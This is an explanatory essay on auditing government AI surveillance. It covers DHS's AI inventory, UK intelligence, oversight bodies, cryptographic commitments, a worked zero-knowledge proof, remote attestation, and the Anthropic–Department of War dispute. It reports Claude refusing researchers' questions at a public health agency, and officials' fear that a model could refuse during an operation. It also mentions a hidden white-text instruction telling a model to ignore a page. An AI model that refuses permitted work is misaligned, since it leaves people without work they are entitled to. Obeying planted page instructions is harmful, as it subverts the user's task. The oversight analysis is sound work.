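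DHS posted its update in July, months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that CBP no longer classified an identity-checking app for travellers as high-impact, gave no reason for the downgrade, and erased the risk information it had entered earlier. In another case, the department gave as its reason that the output of a visa database was not a principal basis for any decision. Outsiders should therefore save dated copies of the inventory, because a deleted entry may be the best public record of the risks an agency once recognised.

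*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) argues that DHS avoids the high-risk label by pointing out that a person reviews the output, and calls this defence a fallacy. The department could test how much a score influences officers' decisions by hiding it from some of them.

Outside reviewers disagree about whether DHS's AI inventory meets its own rules. GAO found in February 2026 that it contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory* (2026). In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. The findings may differ partly because the reviewers measured different things. GAO's finding was about whether the required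 information was present, and a completed field can still fail to show how often a tool is wrong.

Inventories can also include systems that don't belong. GAO found in an earlier review that one of the two cybersecurity tools DHS had listed wasn't AI. Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is 'not accurate'* (2024) says this cast doubt on the reliability of the whole list.

The department's internal rules are no more reliable than its list. Its current AI policy took effect in September 2026 and bans improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. But FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* reports that the chief AI officer may waive any requirement, including the bans, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. A critic at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, noted that waivers need no independent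 review and have no expiry date. An oversight body should ask for the full list of waivers before it relies on any rule in the policy.

### Working from scraps in the UK

Outsiders have even less to read about British intelligence. In November 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study of how the UK agencies use AI and how the law regulates them. It concludes that intelligence agencies are probably using AI to summarise and translate material, find key information in large datasets, analyse sentiment and profile people.

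The word "probably" matters because the group inferred much of this. The group acknowledges that it relied on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries' uses and from what the available tools can do. According to Privacy International's companion essay, the researchers worked from leaked documents, official statements and vaguely worded procurement requests.

The study's evidence is stronger for some uses of AI than for others. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 said publicly that their agencies used AI for tasks from summarising to finding important information, so the study's claims about those tasks are fairly well supported. The study also cites a 2021 report that Amazon would host data for British intelligence agencies. This shows that the agencies can store and process a lot of data, but not that they use it to profile anyone. An inspector could use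 the study's list of likely uses as questions for each agency.

The study's legal analysis is easier to check because the statutes are public. It finds that intelligence agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps. Readers can dispute this interpretation without knowing what software the agencies run.

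### Inspectors who can see inside

Oversight bodies can demand what researchers have to infer, though most of them can't stop a system they object to.

| Body | Access | What it can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|
| UK: Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) | Inspects agencies and their records | Its judges can refuse to approve warrants |
| France: CNCTR | Permanent access to authorised algorithms | Gives opinions; the Council of State rules if the prime minister overrides an unfavourable one |
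| Netherlands: CTIVD, the intelligence review committee | Direct access to the services' systems | Mostly reports; can issue binding orders in complaints and on some cyber operations |
| Canada: National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) | Almost all records except cabinet secrets | Makes recommendations |
| US inspectors general | Records of their own departments | Make recommendations |
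| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) | Federal counterterrorism records | Advises the president and Congress |

Power over warrants is of limited use here because a judge usually approves a bulk warrant before any model has picked anyone out. Someone has to inspect the selections afterwards, which takes engineers and time. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) has a panel of scientists to advise it on technology. In January 2025, President Trump removed three members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), leaving it without the quorum it needs for formal action.

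The French commission has been unusually frank about its limits. In September 2025 its president, Vincent Mazauric, told members of parliament behind closed doors that it had 22 staff, 14 of whom handled cases, for about 100,000 surveillance requests a year, according to the minutes (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 84*, 2025). That is about 400 requests each working day. If the 14 did nothing else, each request would get about 17 minutes of one person's time, but they also carry out 120 to 130 inspections a year.

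Mazauric said that six algorithms had been authorised and five were running. Each searches a defined group of people for certain behavioural signals, which he said he could not describe. He denied that this was mass surveillance. The commission asks the agencies about each algorithm's purpose and reasoning, and whether it would flag too many people or too few. One that produced a single alert every six months, for example, might not be necessary. This is a sensible test of how many alerts an algorithm produces, but it doesn't establish how many are correct.

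Mazauric also said that agencies call some files matters of sovereignty and refuse the commission access to them, on the ground that the information came from human sources or elsewhere and not from techniques the commission reviews. If an agency trained a model on such a file, the inspectors could examine the algorithm but couldn't trace the labels it learned from. Mazauric wanted access to anything within the commission's remit, wherever an agency stored it, and had asked each agency for a map of its data.

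For several months the commission's staff had been using the search tool that one agency's analysts use every day, and Mazauric said it had greatly increased what the staff could do. He considered a lack of technical skill the main risk the commission faced.

American inspectors' published findings are mostly about management. The DHS inspector general reported in early 2025 that the department had issued AI guidance and appointed a chief AI officer but still needed to do more to govern its systems. Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* quotes the warning that without such governance the department was at greater risk of infringing "the safety and rights of the American people". A panel of experts convened by GAO named ten main privacy challenges in government AI. According to FedScoop's *OMB's AI guidance falls short on privacy,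 watchdog says*, GAO found that OMB's guidance fully addressed only two. Auditing models that contain sensitive information was among the eight it addressed only in part.

These findings help an auditor see which controls are missing. None of them includes an error rate for a model, so she can't use them to judge whether the flags are accurate.

### Committing to a version

An agency can prove some facts about its model without releasing it. The simplest method is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes what the agency had on a given date without revealing it.

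Suppose the agency puts version 7 of its courier model into use on 1 March. It joins the weights, the feature code and the threshold into one file, adds a long secret random number, and runs the result through a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short string of characters called its fingerprint. The agency gives the fingerprint to the inspector and keeps the file. She can't reconstruct the file from the fingerprint, and the random number stops her from testing guesses about its contents.

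Suppose an auditor asks in September to see the model that was in use in March. The agency can't pass off an altered version, because even a tiny change to one weight would produce a different fingerprint from the one registered in March, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. The agency could still cheat by registering ten versions in March and choosing the most flattering one later, so the register should identify the single version in use at any time.

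### Checking a score without seeing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement would be "the registered model gives this phone this score". The principle works with small numbers.

A model has two secret weights, 4 for cell towers and 1 for night calls. A phone measures 2 on towers and 1 on night calls, so its score is 4 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9. When it registers the model, the agency picks a secret random number for each weight, 2 and 3, and commits to the weights using the public numbers 2 and 3 as bases. It publishes only the remainders after division by 23:

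*towers: 2⁴ × 3² = 144, remainder 6*

*night calls: 2¹ × 3³ = 54, remainder 8*

To prove the score, the agency tells the inspector the score, 9, and combines its random numbers in the same way as the weights: 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7. She knows the phone's measurements, so she can calculate both sides:

*from the commitments: 6² × 8¹ = 288, remainder 12*

*from the claimed score: 2⁹ × 3⁷ = 1,119,744, remainder 12*

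The remainders match. If the agency had claimed a score of 10 with the same random number, the second remainder would have been 1. The inspector has checked the arithmetic without learning that the weights are 4 and 1.

A real system uses enormous numbers, since anyone could break this one by hand. It also has to hide the exact scores, because each score is an equation in the weights, and the scores of two different phones would be enough to work out both weights. More elaborate proofs show only that the score passed the threshold.

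The computation needed for a proof rises quickly with the size of the model, because the proof has to cover every step of the calculation. Bicakci judges such proofs impractical for language models with tens of billions of weights. A weighted sum of 80 features should be far easier to prove, so an agency that wants to prove its scores has another reason to keep its model small.

### Letting the hardware vouch for the software

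Remote attestation works for larger models, but the inspector has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The agency runs the model in a sealed part of the processor (a trusted execution environment) that even the computer's operating system can't read. When the software loads, the processor calculates a fingerprint of it and signs a report containing that fingerprint, using a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer.

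The inspector sends a fresh random number, which the report must include so that nobody can replay an old report. She then checks the signature, the random number, and whether the fingerprint matches the version she expects. According to Bicakci, Microsoft already offers a service that runs language models this way.

Bicakci's design for grant agencies produces a signed record for every decision. The record contains the time, the output, and fingerprints of the original document, the cleaned text given to the model, the model itself, and its instructions. The cleaning step would help an agency that reads foreign websites. A hostile site could use white text to hide an instruction telling the model to ignore the page, and the record would show that the software had found suspicious text.

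### One flag, start to finish

Suppose these methods are used together. On 14 May, the courier model gives a phone a score of 0.91, just above the threshold of 0.90. The sealed processor signs a record of the event. In September the phone's owner, a delivery driver, complains to an oversight body.

The inspector first checks that the signature is genuine. She then compares the model's fingerprint in the record with the register, which shows version 7 in force on that day. Finally, she takes the phone record from the agency's archive, calculates its fingerprint, and finds that it matches the one the processor signed.

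She can now be fairly sure that the approved version produced the flag from this record, and that nobody raised the score afterwards. If the fingerprint had matched version 8, which the agency didn't approve until June, she would have found a breach without examining the model's weights.

The checks so far don't help the driver, because the model worked as the agency said it would. Version 7 may have learned from labels that informers supplied, and nine in ten phones above its threshold may belong to innocent people. A model that flagged people for visiting a mosque would also pass every check. The processor would also have signed a mistake in the input, such as the phone company recording the wrong owner. Bicakci likewise says that attestation doesn't show that the model made a good decision.

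An agency can extend the method by proving results for many cases at once. It could run version 7 in the sealed processor on 100,000 phones that the inspector chose, and prove that it flagged eight of them. It could also prove that changing the passenger's nationality altered no flag in 10,000 test bookings. But someone still has to decide which phones belong in the sample and which of them actually belong to couriers, and no proof about the software can settle whether eight false alarms are acceptable.

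### Who holds the model and the logs

When an agency buys a model, the evidence may be split between companies. A 2026 court order describes one such arrangement in unusual detail. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic made this group of models for national security users and supplied it through partner companies' platforms.

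The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic couldn't directly see how the department used the models. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores, and the tool couldn't block anything. The usage policy for the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy a purely contractual limit, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

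An inspector checking whether analysts had used the model to pick out Americans would learn little from Anthropic. She would need logs from the department or the platform partner. She would have to ask Anthropic about the training data, but the department's inspector general may have no power to compel the company to answer. The best way to fix this is for the purchase contract to give inspectors a right to the supplier's records.

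### The Anthropic dispute

In late 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws weren't written to address, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that it wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions without human involvement.

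The department held that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use an emergency production law to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March the department designated the company a risk under two laws.

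In court, officials also cited a fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). As evidence, they said that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that the company had never objected to particular military operations. Claude's refusals happened at a public health agency using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

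The courts reached opposite results under the two laws. In August, the California court found that one designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could secretly alter the models after delivery, and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque model. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which criticises the ruling, says the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The dissenting judge disagreed with the majority's view that this second law did not require malicious intent.

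The designation under the second law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 18 November, the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The judges had not decided two days later, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely.

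That same day, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are broader than the two the California court says Anthropic insisted on.

The worry about updates applies to every supplier. A department could detect any change by registering a fingerprint of each version it received. The fingerprint would not reveal refusals the supplier had trained into the approved version, so the department would still have to test for those before relying on the model. The dispute also shows a weakness in using contracts to limit surveillance. Anthropic could refuse to sell the model without its two bans, but after the sale it could not know whether anyone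 broke them.

### The terms of OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department covering classified work. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* quotes terms published by early March 2026. They require the department's intelligence work to follow the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and other existing rules. The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", which the department understands to rule out deliberate tracking with data bought from companies. Another clause forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

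On paper, OpenAI's contract also restricts surveillance of Americans. Just Security asks what "intentionally" and "unconstrained" mean, and an auditor would have trouble applying either word. Suppose an analyst has the model summarise 5,000 messages sent to a foreign suspect, and 300 of them come from Americans. She didn't set out to monitor the 300, so the department could say she hadn't intentionally used the system for domestic surveillance, even if the model then ranked them by how suspicious they seemed. "Unconstrained" is hard to audit because almost any internal rule could count as a constraint.

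An inspector could test a contract clause that describes events that leave a record. For example, the contract could require analysts to enter a legal reason before making any request that ranks or profiles a known American, and require the department to keep every prompt and output for five years. An inspector could then sample 200 of these requests and count those with no reason attached.
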